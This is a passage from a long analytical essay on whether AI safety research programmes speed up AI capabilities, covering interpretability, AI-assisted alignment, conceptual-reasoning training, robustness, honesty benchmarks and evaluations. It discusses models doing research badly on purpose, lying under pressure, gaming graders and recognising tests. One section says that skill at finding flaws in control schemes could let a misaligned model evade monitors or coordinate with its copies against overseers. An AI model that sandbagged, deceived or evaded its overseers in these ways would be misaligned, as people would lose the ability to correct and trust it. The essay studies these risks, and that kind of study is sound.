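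James Payor disagreed. He admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful. In his view, improving a network is easier than understanding it, so capabilities researchers will often be first to use a shared insight. H3 is a fair example, since it appeared within a year of the research that inspired it. Nate Soares wanted a large community of interpretability researchers who shared results with one another but not publicly.

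Nanda wanted to publish nearly everything. He thought "do no harm" was too high a standard for a growing field, and that research too harmful to publish was usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper, another researcher, made a similar point about risky projects and noted that techniques for making networks more interpretable often make them less capable.

The case for publishing seems stronger, at least for tools that detect problems. If a company relied on a secret tool, no one outside the company could check that it worked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders who cannot inspect Claude can still find out when the method fails. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, did the same for a simpler tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

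### Why success could change the verdict

Interpretability may have a good record so far only because it has been too weak to help anyone much. Hobbhahn and Chan expected its value for capabilities to grow in proportion to its value for alignment. Another contributor, Lucius, thought that real alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Somebody who could do that would very likely also know how to build a better one. Lucius compared the problem to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into knowledge for reactors and knowledge for bombs.

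The risk also varies greatly between papers. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that a breakthrough in understanding superposition might cut the computation a transformer needs by a factor of ten, while most papers would change almost nothing. If so, researchers can learn little from a long run of harmless publications about the risk of a rare large advance.

Since then, two leading teams have moved away from the kind of research that worried Lucius most. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems, as they describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim for a complete account of how models work. Over the past year it has put more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring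 models for unexpressed misalignment and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

A monitor can detect that a model represents its situation as a test without showing an engineer how to make the model more capable. Finding the causes of a model's behavior is closer to ordinary debugging, so it carries a greater risk of improving capabilities. Anthropic's investigations of the 2026 hacking incidents depended partly on what the models had represented about their surroundings when they acted. A method that can explain why a model failed to use evidence that a target was real could probably also help explain why it failed to use a clue in a scientific problem.

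### Interpretability under the three tests

Most interpretability research passes the method test, because reading a model's activations doesn't change its weights. Projects that alter training need benchmark scores from before and after the change, and the persona-vector results suggest that some would pass. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask what others could do with the work, and a rule based on that broader question would exclude much more. Olsson and colleagues didn't make any model more capable, but their findings helped Fu and colleagues design a new one. A reviewer applying the broader rule would probably allow narrow monitors but reject attempts to understand a model fully.

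The correlation test does not give a settled answer. Ren and colleagues had no auditing benchmarks in 2024. These now exist, but the auditors are often AI agents, and natural language autoencoders start as copies of the model under study. More capable models may therefore well run better investigations and write better explanations. Researchers would have to keep both the agent and the target model fixed to find out whether a new tool had improved the audit.

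A strict acceleration test would exclude all interpretability research if H3 brought more powerful AI forward by even a day. It would also exclude the audit of Opus 4.6, because a company that can find hidden faults can sell its models with more confidence. Without such audits, the company would have to judge from outputs alone whether a model was well behaved or had only recognised that it was being tested, which is getting harder as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

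## Using AI to do alignment research

Researchers can use existing models as assistants in alignment research, as with the AI agents that used natural language autoencoders to audit a deliberately misaligned model. They can also build tools and data that make models better at alignment research in particular. Or they can raise general ability in the hope that models will eventually take over the research (handoff). The strict rule mostly permits using assistants and plainly forbids raising general ability, so the dispute is mainly about the specialised tools and data.

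### What models can and cannot yet do

A researcher can describe an experiment in plain language and have an AI model write and run the code. This help is improving quickly. One researcher who trains models for such work finds Claude Opus 5.5 much more useful for empirical alignment research than Opus 4.1. Models also produce material for experiments. For example, Claude wrote the ethical advice that Anthropic trained it on.

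AI systems are much less useful for work that calls for judgement, as METR found when it asked them to design evaluations. Much of the difference comes from training, because a program can check code but not an argument about the aims of future AI systems. Progress in safety is also harder to measure than progress in capabilities, which shows up quickly in revenue, so AI will probably speed up safety research less than capabilities research if nobody intervenes.

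### The case for training skills that nobody can check

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses "conceptual reasoning" to mean reasoning about questions where evidence is limited, nobody can verify the answer in practice, and people have to rely on argument. Decision theory and AI governance raise many such questions.

Several writers want to train this skill on purpose. In "How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?", Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research argue that an AI would need to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions before people could leave alignment research to it. Because they think handing over is safer when the AI is less capable overall, they suggest advancing the skills that alignment research needs while pushing general capabilities as little as possible, and they acknowledge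 the trade-off.

In "Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach", Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, proposes making AIs better at strategy so that they could help bring about a pause in AI development. Dai adds that the AIs would have to be aligned first, and that better strategists could also make matters worse. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that any joint project between countries should selectively accelerate helpful capabilities.

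A related proposal from May 2026 concerns mathematical theory. Its author expected AI to be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, but knew of almost nobody building the infrastructure to turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics useful for safety. WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* mentions that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry that same month, which gives the forecast some support. This proposal is much easier to reconcile with the strict rule than the others, because it uses an ability that companies are already developing and doesn't need to add to it.

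*Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), by the alignment theorist Abram Demski, bases its case for urgency on the worry that a company will ask an early, powerful AI how to align its much stronger successor, then act on an answer that looks right but isn't. Demski had kept getting proofs with the same flaw when trying to use models for mathematical research. Developers can quickly test whether a proposed change improves the next model in the short term, but its long-term effects are harder to check. An AI could therefore be good enough to speed up its own development while its alignment work was still convincing nonsense. Demski tentatively concluded that safety researchers might work on some capabilities themselves, especially ones that make AI reasoning more truthful.

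A commenter objected that "AI that produces slop" is almost another name for AI that doesn't work very well. If fixing the slop brings helpful and dangerous abilities forward by the same amount, safety researchers gain nothing. If they only wanted better AI help, they could get it by waiting six months.

Suppose AI will become useful for alignment theory in 24 months and dangerous in 26, which leaves two months to use its help. If a project brings the useful skill forward by six months and the danger by one, that period grows to seven months, but everyone else has one month less before AI becomes dangerous. If the project brings both forward by six months, the period is still two months and everyone else has six months less. The case for training alignment-relevant skills depends on which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

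### Measuring and training conceptual reasoning

Cooper and Oesterheld, of Redwood Research, built their index with colleagues there and at Anthropic. It combines three benchmarks. The largest part, LMCA, has 1,461 arguments against 560 written positions and tests whether a model rates the arguments as experts do. ACCoRD tests consistency. For example, a model that gives a claim a 40% chance of being true shouldn't give a 50% chance that this claim and another are both true. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, about situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model deals with near copies of itself.

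LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the other two for 20% each. Experts don't fully agree with one another, so even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85 on LMCA. That puts the ceiling for the index at

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to use the LMCA ratings to improve the skill. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, to rate each critique with a single digit and no written reasoning. They measured error as the weighted share of critique pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order. Training on a few hundred expert-rated critiques closed about half the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In a follow-up on one split of the data, longer training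 on only 262 critiques cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

Most of the gain came from recognising bad arguments. Before training, Qwen gave 29% of the worst model-written critiques in one test set a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, and after training it gave none of them a score that high. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had learned more than a few telltale phrases. This is impressive for so little data. But the trained model only judges arguments, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether training another model against it produces better arguments. They expect such training to push the other model towards exploiting the judge, much as happened with Kenton and colleagues' model.

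### Do alignment and AI development need the same skills?

In 2026 a critic of this kind of work published a detailed case against it, calling it a bad bet compared with the alternatives but not claiming to be sure that it did more harm than good. A researcher who had worked on a decision-theory dataset for language models wrote a long reply.

The critic mainly argued that the same weaknesses limit AI in both alignment and capabilities research. Current models handle messy concepts badly and are unreliable when there is no right answer to check against. A model without those faults would be better at alignment research, but also at designing new architectures and choosing promising lines of capabilities research.

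The defender replied that people confuse the complaint that models are bad at philosophy with the complaint that they aren't creative. Developers can already train creativity on problems with checkable answers, by letting a model make a billion attempts at a hard mathematics problem and rewarding the one that contains a clever new idea. In philosophy nobody could pick out that one attempt, so training would probably reward noise, or answers that fool the grader. A company that wanted more inventive AI engineers would therefore have little reason to train them on philosophy. The defender added that questions about what an AI *should* value, unlike most engineering questions, don't reduce to predictions about the world.

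Much alignment research resembles ordinary AI development, since researchers in both write code, run experiments and analyse the results. The defender answered that safety researchers can leave those tasks for the companies to automate.

The reply works well for moral philosophy and decision theory. Another commenter doubted that a model that reasoned like a good human philosopher would invent something comparable to the attention mechanism, and that seems right. But the reply is weaker for research judgement. Choosing which of ten unproven ideas deserves a month of work is a conceptual question with no quick check, and both kinds of laboratory face it all the time. If training on arguments improves that judgement, the externality could be large.

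### Does a narrow skill stay narrow?

Training a model in a skill that is of little use for building AI might still improve its other skills. The critic pointed out that training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and that the simple prompt "think step by step" led to today's reasoning models, which spend much longer on a problem before they answer.

The defender had heard otherwise from capabilities researchers, who often reject proposed philosophy datasets as too far from the tasks their customers care about. In these researchers' experience, small-scale training on one type of task usually doesn't carry over to very different tasks. The defender accepted that longer reasoning and training models to follow instructions are exceptions.

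Both of those exceptions are techniques, and a technique that works in one field is easy to try in another. A team could instead produce data, such as recordings of philosophers' discussions, test questions, or the prompts and grading instructions for an existing training method. None of this would give a company a new way to train engineers. The critic's warning applies much more to new training methods, and the defender agreed that inventing general ones was not the best use of a safety researcher's time.

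The defender also described how training could improve a model in one field without improving it in another. While working on the decision-theory dataset, the team sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 recommend an action on the grounds that 0 is greater than 1. The defender couldn't remember these models making such wild mistakes in other mathematical work. The models presumably knew the arithmetic but failed to use it in an unfamiliar setting. A few examples could correct that without making the models better at arithmetic.

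The judge experiment could have tested this directly, but the published results include no scores for mathematics, coding or general knowledge from before or after training. Training on English critiques also improved the model's ratings of Mandarin translations, though less consistently until the researchers trained it for longer, so the skill carried over between languages. The missing scores matter to the dispute because the critic would have changed position if shown a narrow skill that researchers had improved by a method with no wider use.

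### Work that needs calendar time

Some safety work can't go much faster however good the tools become. People need time to campaign for a pause, raise money for a new research programme, or develop technology for verifying how countries use their computing power. If AI progress speeds up, they will have less time for all of this.

An older argument against trading capabilities for alignment rests on the same point, illustrated with numbers. Suppose that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four problems that each take 25 years of sequential thought. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up the first part but doesn't shorten the 25 years. Research that speeds up AI can therefore do net harm even if it adds more to alignment than to capabilities, because the alignment work it adds may be the parallel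 kind, which was never scarce.

AI labour complicates this, since a model that thinks faster than a person could also complete sequential steps faster. Another commenter argued that better AI researchers would increase the total amount of good safety research done before the point of no return. The critic accepted that AI labour could make up much of the lost time in research but not in politics. Access to AI models from six months in the future would greatly help an AI company but would hardly help someone working in Congress pass a bill.

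The critic seems right about Congress, but the size of this harm depends on how much the project speeds up AI. If a philosophy dataset makes powerful AI arrive an hour sooner, campaigners have one hour less to work.

Strategic skill raises a further problem. AI companies will have the best models and the most computing power, so the critic expected any improvement in AI lobbying to help them most, and they would probably not lobby for a pause. The defender answered that researchers should instead train models to assess whether a pause is justified, which would favour whichever side was right. That is a better target, although a company could still ignore the assessment.

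### Skill or trust?

A model that can do excellent alignment research might still do it badly on purpose, or tell its users what they want to hear. The critic thought trust would limit handoff more than skill would, because more capable models will probably become good at the research anyway, while nobody yet knows how to reliably prevent even ordinary faults such as sycophancy. The critic therefore argued that safety researchers should work on alignment directly, for example by stopping models from recognising tests or by learning how each stage of training shapes their behaviour. The critic considered this work at least as useful for handoff, and less risky.

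The defender replied that current models are aligned well enough that extra skill makes them more helpful, as the difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 5.5 showed. When a fault such as gaming the grader does make a model less helpful, the fix often looks like ordinary capabilities work, such as building graders that are harder to fool.

This reply holds for assistants whose work people can check. If Opus 5.5 writes code for an experiment, a researcher can run the code and look for mistakes. The reply is less convincing for handoff, which would be most dangerous in conceptual research, because there are no known answers to check against and a persuasive bad argument may pass for a good one. The better models get at argument, the more it matters whether they are honest. Skill still matters too, since Qwen's habit of praising very bad critiques would have made it useless as a reviewer even if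 it had been entirely honest.

Another participant noted that handoff also requires computing power and access to the best models. Safety researchers could secure both without making any model more capable, so starting there is safer than starting with training.

### Would the companies do it anyway?

Much of the defence rests on the claim that AI companies already work so hard on general capabilities that a few outsiders can add almost nothing. In an earlier round of the debate, one participant roughly guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%, or less than about 18 days over five years. The group that builds philosophy datasets is far smaller than a tenth of the field.

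*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this kind of excuse. It argues that anyone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe should demand much stronger evidence than "others would soon do the same work" before speeding up AI. The warning is fair as a general rule, because people are poor judges of whether their own work is dispensable, but it doesn't show that a particular dataset would speed up AI.

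The critic thought the defence contradicted itself. Its supporters seemed to believe that conceptual reasoning was easy to improve, that it overlapped with general capabilities, and that outsiders could hardly improve general capabilities because the companies had already made the easy improvements. But if conceptual reasoning is easy to improve and overlaps with general capabilities, then general capabilities should be easy to improve too.

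The defender answered with the example of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of them could make a language model far better at debating ethics in Ainu by supplying text that no company had collected. Debating ethics in Ainu overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, but the speaker couldn't improve the model's English much.

This answer removes the contradiction. If skill at philosophy is half general reasoning, which companies train intensively, and half specific habits that nobody trains, a safety team can quickly improve the habits while leaving general reasoning almost unchanged. The beliefs conflict only if the easy gains are in general reasoning. The judge experiment gives mixed evidence about where those gains are. A few hundred ratings made a large difference, as we would expect if companies had neglected the skill. But Opus 4.8 was the better judge without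 this training, so ordinary progress also improves the skill.

Supporters who discount the harm of this research because companies would make the same progress anyway must therefore discount its benefits too. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated in August that scores on LMCA would begin to level off about a year later if the trend continued. If companies will produce good conceptual reasoners anyway, training them now benefits safety only by making them available some months earlier. That head start could still be valuable, as in the earlier example with seven months instead of two.

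The argument is also weaker for open models. The critic thought these might be easier to advance than the best private models, and also dangerous. A dataset that is redundant at Anthropic could be new to a developer with a smaller budget. Cooper and colleagues share LMCA only on request, which gives them some control over who uses it.

### Skills useful for a takeover

The defender thought the critic had overlooked a more serious externality. Some skills would help an AI escape human control but are of little commercial interest to companies. One is finding flaws in control schemes, the monitoring and restrictions meant to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Safety researchers have good reason to want a model that can find such flaws so they can fix them, but a misaligned model could use the same skill to evade the controls.

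Nobody else is training this skill, so it can't be assumed that models would acquire it anyway. A small team could therefore have a large effect on it, which makes the safety project worthwhile but also dangerous. The strategic competence that Dai describes raises the same concern. Decision theory may too, since a model that reasons well about its own copies might find it easier to coordinate with them against its overseers.

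The strict rule misses most of this danger, as it does with model organisms, because skill at defeating a monitor is too narrow to affect ΔC. A general gain in planning would break the rule but might do less harm than that skill. WX Blog proposes a more useful check that measures good qualities of reasoning alongside bad ones. For example, a team that trained a model to give consistent probabilities would also test whether the model had become more inclined or better able to deceive people. No one has published such results for the conceptual reasoning work, but a team could run these tests before releasing its data.

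### How the three tests treat this work

Using an existing model as an assistant passes the method test because the model's weights stay the same. A tool such as JargonBot, which explains technical terms to LessWrong readers, passes for the same reason. Software that makes a model a better research agent could fail, just as a better scaffold could in frontier evaluations. Raising models' general ability so that alignment research can be handed off to them fails, because the work is intended to increase capabilities.

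Training on conceptual reasoning is harder to classify. It would pass a test based on benchmark scores if scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge did not change, but it would probably fail on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list, which includes reasoning and researching. The index does not change any model, but Cooper and colleagues built it to help improve conceptual reasoning, so it fails the broader test of whether others can use the work to raise capabilities.

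Nobody has published a correlation between the index and general capabilities. It is probably high, since scores have risen steadily with each company's most capable models. It isn't perfect, though, because Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their own company's models on many other benchmarks but not on this one. Even a high correlation would count only against the index, not against training a model on 262 critiques.

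The strict acceleration test excludes nearly everything, including the use of AI assistants, because a safety team that pays for a coding model helps fund the next one. It also excludes a philosophy dataset that saves an AI company one hour, even if the dataset gives alignment researchers a competent reviewer six months sooner.

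## What the rule leaves, and whether it can replace what it excludes

How much of the six programmes the strict rule excludes depends on which test a reviewer uses.

| Programme | Method test | Correlation test | Acceleration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Fails for a general assistant if following instructions counts as a capability; training on values may pass | Fails, because preference scores rise with capability | Fails |
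| Scalable oversight | Passes if no model is trained; debate training and trained critics fail | Common question sets fail; catching backdoors may pass | Fails almost without exception |
| Model organisms | Mostly passes, though few teams have measured it | Mostly passes | Fails if the results help developers fix their products |
| Frontier evaluations | Passes, except for better scaffolds | Passes as a measure of hazard; fails as a ranking of skill | Fails |
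| Interpretability | Mostly passes | Unsettled | Fails |
| AI for alignment research | Using existing models passes; raising general ability fails; narrow training is unmeasured | Conceptual reasoning scores probably fail | Fails, even for paying to use an assistant |

The acceleration test excludes nearly everything. The method test mostly allows work that studies a model and excludes work that improves one, so research on evaluations, model organisms and interpretability largely passes, while much of preference learning and scalable oversight fails. Many of the papers that pass would fail if the reviewer also asked, as Hendrycks and Mazeika do, whether other people could use the work to raise capabilities.

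### What the authors of the softer standard would keep

In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside assessed how much progress in each of a dozen areas of safety research would add to general capabilities. They thought researchers could easily avoid externalities in most of them. Calibration research, like anomaly detection, usually leaves the model unchanged. Research on "trojans", planted faults that leave a model behaving normally until a secret trigger appears, uses methods too specialised to help with much else. The list also included adversarial robustness, honesty, and machine ethics, which covers the moral values discussed under preference learning.

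They also made distinctions within research areas. Adversarial examples written by people seemed to make language models more capable in general, while automated attacks had little such effect. In cyberdefence, they favoured programs that detect malicious software over programs that break into systems. They would discourage work in any new area if it began to improve general capabilities.

This list overlaps with the six programmes, since a model with a planted trojan is a model organism. Hendrycks and Woodside also kept interpretability, which they call "transparency", because they saw no sign that it was helping anyone build better models. So the published standard was never meant to exclude everything in the table.

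### Robustness

To fool an image classifier, an attacker looks for the small change δ to a picture *x* that does the most damage:

maximise Loss(*x* + δ, correct label), with no colour value changing by more than ε

The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. In a standard attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker repeatedly nudges every colour value in the direction that raises the loss and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Ren and colleagues set this limit, ε, at 8/255 in the tests for *Safetywashing*, so a value on the 0 to 255 scale could move by at most 8.

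Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 picture by a weight of size 0.001 and adds up the results. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, random changes of 8/255 would typically shift the total by about 0.01, because most of them cancel out. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can shift it by 4.7.

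Classifiers can learn to resist such attacks through adversarial training, but they don't become resistant just by becoming more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −41.8% between ordinary accuracy and resistance to PGD. The correlation was 97.9% between accuracy and scores on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally confusing photographs that researchers also use to measure robustness, so a team could raise its ImageNet-A score just by building a more accurate classifier. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, which is the opposite of a capability externality.

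With chatbots, attackers change the wording of a prompt until the model does something it should refuse. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports scores on a test with 31 such methods. Only 40% of models scored above 80, and a fifth below 60. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. FAR.AI could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Other developers already had defences against every type of weakness FAR.AI found. The companies with weaker safeguards could therefore catch up without making their models more capable, which is good evidence that robustness can improve separately from capability.

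### Splitting truthfulness into three

Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. The split matters because only accuracy, meaning how well a model's beliefs match the world, is plainly a general capability. Someone who sets out to make a model "more truthful" may only make it more knowledgeable. Hendrycks has argued that a model trained to seek truth above all else would be a general research assistant, which companies would probably use for capabilities research.

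Suppose a model believes the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Under pressure, it gives the opposite answer 30% of the time, whether its belief is right or wrong. It then gives 62 right answers, of which 56 are honest and 6 are lies that happen to be true. Training that stops the lying raises the total to 80 without changing the model's beliefs, so its accuracy in the sense above stays at 80%.

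To measure honesty separately, researchers have to find out what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count something as a belief if the model says it consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. Each test concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model answers a neutral question about the fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts it also answers two related questions. It then gets a prompt that makes a false answer convenient, for instance in a press statement. Another model works out what each response claimed, and a program compares the claims. If *B* is the belief and *S* the statement under pressure, the model has lied when *S* ≠ *B*, and

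honesty score = 1 − P(lie)

The benchmark has 1,500 such tests. Its creators tested 30 leading models, and none of those they reported on was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

That pattern may not have lasted. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, the best models now score about 96%, though many are still near 50%. *Smarter models lie less* compared leaderboard scores with three capability benchmarks and found correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52. The lowest could easily be chance, but the other two are above 0.4, the limit *Safetywashing* used for a low correlation. Companies may simply have put more effort into honesty when training their newer models, which are also more capable. Even so, a reviewer using the correlation test would have passed honesty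 research easily in early 2025 and might now reject it.

The leaderboard scores also overstate the models' honesty, because an evasive answer doesn't count as a lie. Scale Labs puts evasions and unclear beliefs at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model with a score of 96% may therefore state its real belief only 61% to 71% of the time.

Honesty research can also have externalities. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that a lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, which developers could then draw on to get more advanced work out of the model. They suggested studying how a model represents truth in general instead of extracting particular facts.

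### When safety work makes a better product

In the example above, a customer sees right answers rise from 62 to 80 and has good reason to pay more. Christiano objected for this reason to calling honesty and robustness research free of externalities.

Events in June 2026 clearly illustrated his objection. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards on using Fable 5 for certain cybersecurity tasks, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, the Washington Examiner reported in *US lifts export controls on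 Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Stronger safeguards helped bring two of the world's most capable models back to the market. A strict acceleration test would therefore reject this robustness work but allow research that never worked on a real product.

Hendrycks replies that a more valuable model isn't necessarily a more capable one. This is a good answer if the reviewer uses the method test, because making Fable 5 harder to jailbreak didn't make anyone better at building AI. But a reviewer who accepts this reply for safeguards has to accept it for much of the work in the table too. An audit that finds a hidden fault makes a model easier to sell without making it more capable, and so does an evaluation that reassures a hospital or a government. None of the three tests keeps all the surviving areas while excluding all six programmes.

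### Would the rule hide what decision-makers need to know?

The main argument against the strict rule is that it would leave people ignorant of what they most need to know about AI. It has four premises:

1. Important choices about AI depend on facts about frontier models.
2. Those facts come mainly from the six programmes.
3. The strict rule excludes those programmes.
4. Research that the rule permits cannot supply the same facts.

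The June suspension supports the claim that choices depend on facts about frontier models. The government was worried about one model's safeguards, and no study of a smaller or older model could have settled that worry. Companies' policies also rely on such facts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 against thresholds in its safety policy, including whether the model could help people with little expertise carry out the main steps of a biological attack.

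Some evidence counts against the premise. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Its expert panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A test result can't change a decision that a company has already made, so the premise holds better for choices about release, access and safeguards than for the choice to keep building. It also holds for governments, which have begun to act on such results. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI, too, received a request to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

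#### Where the facts come from

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides the best count of what company safety teams publish. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to the category it fits best.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, including scalable oversight | 31 | 39% |
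| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |

Human feedback, interpretability, evaluations and model organisms account for 60 of the 80 papers, or 75%. Robustness and honesty account for 13, or 16%. The six programmes make up most of the papers, but the count is old and leaves out the companies' unpublished research and anything they released in a form other than a paper. It also measures attention rather than influence on decisions. For example, a paper on a better way to collect human ratings may improve a product without informing a regulator's decisions.

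Safety reports are more direct evidence, and they rely mostly on one programme, evaluations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) evaluates whether frontier models could copy themselves and how autonomous agents behave in online communities. It also tests remedies, one of which lowered, by up to 62%, a measure of how far models could shift opinions. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy rely on evaluations as well. Preference learning and scalable oversight mostly inform choices that outsiders never see, such as how to train the next model. Interpretability has begun to inform release audits, as with Claude Opus 4.6. The deciding fact in June was about robustness, which is on the permitted list. The premise is right about most of the evidence in safety reports, but more precisely, evaluations supply most of the facts and the other programmes help people interpret the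 results.

#### What the rule excludes

Whether the strict rule excludes the programmes is the weakest point in the argument, because the answer changes with the test.

The method test would mainly exclude RLHF for general assistants, debate training, trained critics, and attempts to make models better researchers. Delaney and colleagues count 31 papers in the category most at risk and 29 across the categories the test would largely spare (interpretability, evaluations and model organisms). So the test could exclude a great deal of safety research, but it would spare most of the kinds that safety reports cite.

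The correlation test applies to benchmarks, so it can't exclude a whole research programme. It would stop oversight researchers from using GPQA and QuALITY, but they could still run experiments that count how many wrong answers a judge accepts.

The premise is true under the acceleration test, which excludes all six programmes. But that test also excludes successful work on robustness and honesty, so it leaves very little permitted research to compare with what is lost. A defender of the rule who wants to keep those areas has to use the method test instead, which also allows most of the evidence for release decisions.

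#### Whether permitted research could fill the gap

Research in the areas the rule leaves already supplies some of the facts. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, publishes a Risk Index that combines six tests of frontier models, listed in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Five cover jailbreaks, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful conduct in text-based games. The sixth tests how useful a model is for answering biology questions that could also help someone do harm. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks but ranked ninth for safety on this index, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first. That difference would matter to a company choosing between them, and the strict rule mostly permits the research that found it.

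A formula from Hendrycks and Mazeika helps show what such tests can't provide:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. Robustness research reduces vulnerability, and monitoring, which includes anomaly detection, reduces exposure. Neither shows how severe the hazard is. If an attacker can break a model's safeguards for $300, the danger is minor when the model can only repeat what is in hacking manuals and severe when it can take over a company's network by itself. Only an evaluation of what the model can do distinguishes the two cases. If the rule excluded frontier evaluations, better jailbreak tests would not make up for the loss.

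Honesty tests have a similar gap. *Smarter models lie less* points out that a capable model may recognise the pressure prompts as a test and behave well for that reason. Researchers then need to look inside the model, or train one with a known fault, to find out whether the test still works. Trojan research produces models with known faults, but Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that natural faults may be hidden very differently from planted ones.

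Cheaper models can help researchers develop the methods. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a month-long competition in July 2026 in which 19 teams tried to build the best AI lie detector. EleutherAI argues that scientists need models open enough to study properly and cheap enough to run. That is a good reason to develop detectors on open models, but a company would still have to check that a detector works on its own model before relying on it.

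Even under the method test, permitted research can't replace experiments on training. To find out whether debate stops a model from fooling its judge, researchers have to train a model through debate, and if the training works, the model will probably also become more accurate. Studying existing judges without training anything wouldn't show what a model learns when its rewards depend on their verdicts. The four-premise argument is therefore strongest for scalable oversight and preference learning, and much weaker for evaluations.

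### Waiting for others to build the capabilities

A defender of the strict rule can accept this and still say the losses are temporary. Safety researchers can follow Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to let others build stronger models before studying them, and meanwhile work on problems that hardly anyone else is tackling.

This is the best case for the rule, and the figures on neglect support it. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside knew of only a handful of people trying to make AI systems averse to power or able to make moral decisions, and of nobody building AI to do moral philosophy. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three companies on safety among interacting AI systems or on controlling systems that might be misaligned. An extra researcher would probably make more difference in these areas than in human feedback, which had 31 papers. The companies also have a commercial reason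 to continue the human feedback research themselves, because it makes their products more useful.

Rapid progress has also shortened the wait for stronger models, so a university group that refuses to build one can often download one a few months later. The security company F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese company, then narrowed the gap by releasing the weights of Kimi K3 in July.

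Christiano agreed with part of the waiting argument. He didn't think safety researchers should scale up models faster to study dangerous behaviour sooner. Much of the apparent value of doing so comes from easy discoveries that someone could make just as well later, and researchers tend to overrate being first. He recommended doing what works on current models and preparing for stronger ones. On this view, a team that wants to study a form of deception that no existing model can carry out should wait.

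His disagreement concerned work in which safety and usefulness improve together. Waiting for a stronger model doesn't separate the two. If a reviewer rejects debate training in 2026 because it raises accuracy by a few points, the reviewer will have the same reason to reject it in 2027. Researchers who keep to the rule would never make even the easy discoveries in that area. The rule would allow the work only after developers had adopted an equally good method, so that the safety researchers' version added nothing new. By then, the method would already be shaping commercial models, and the people most interested in its faults would have had no part in designing it.

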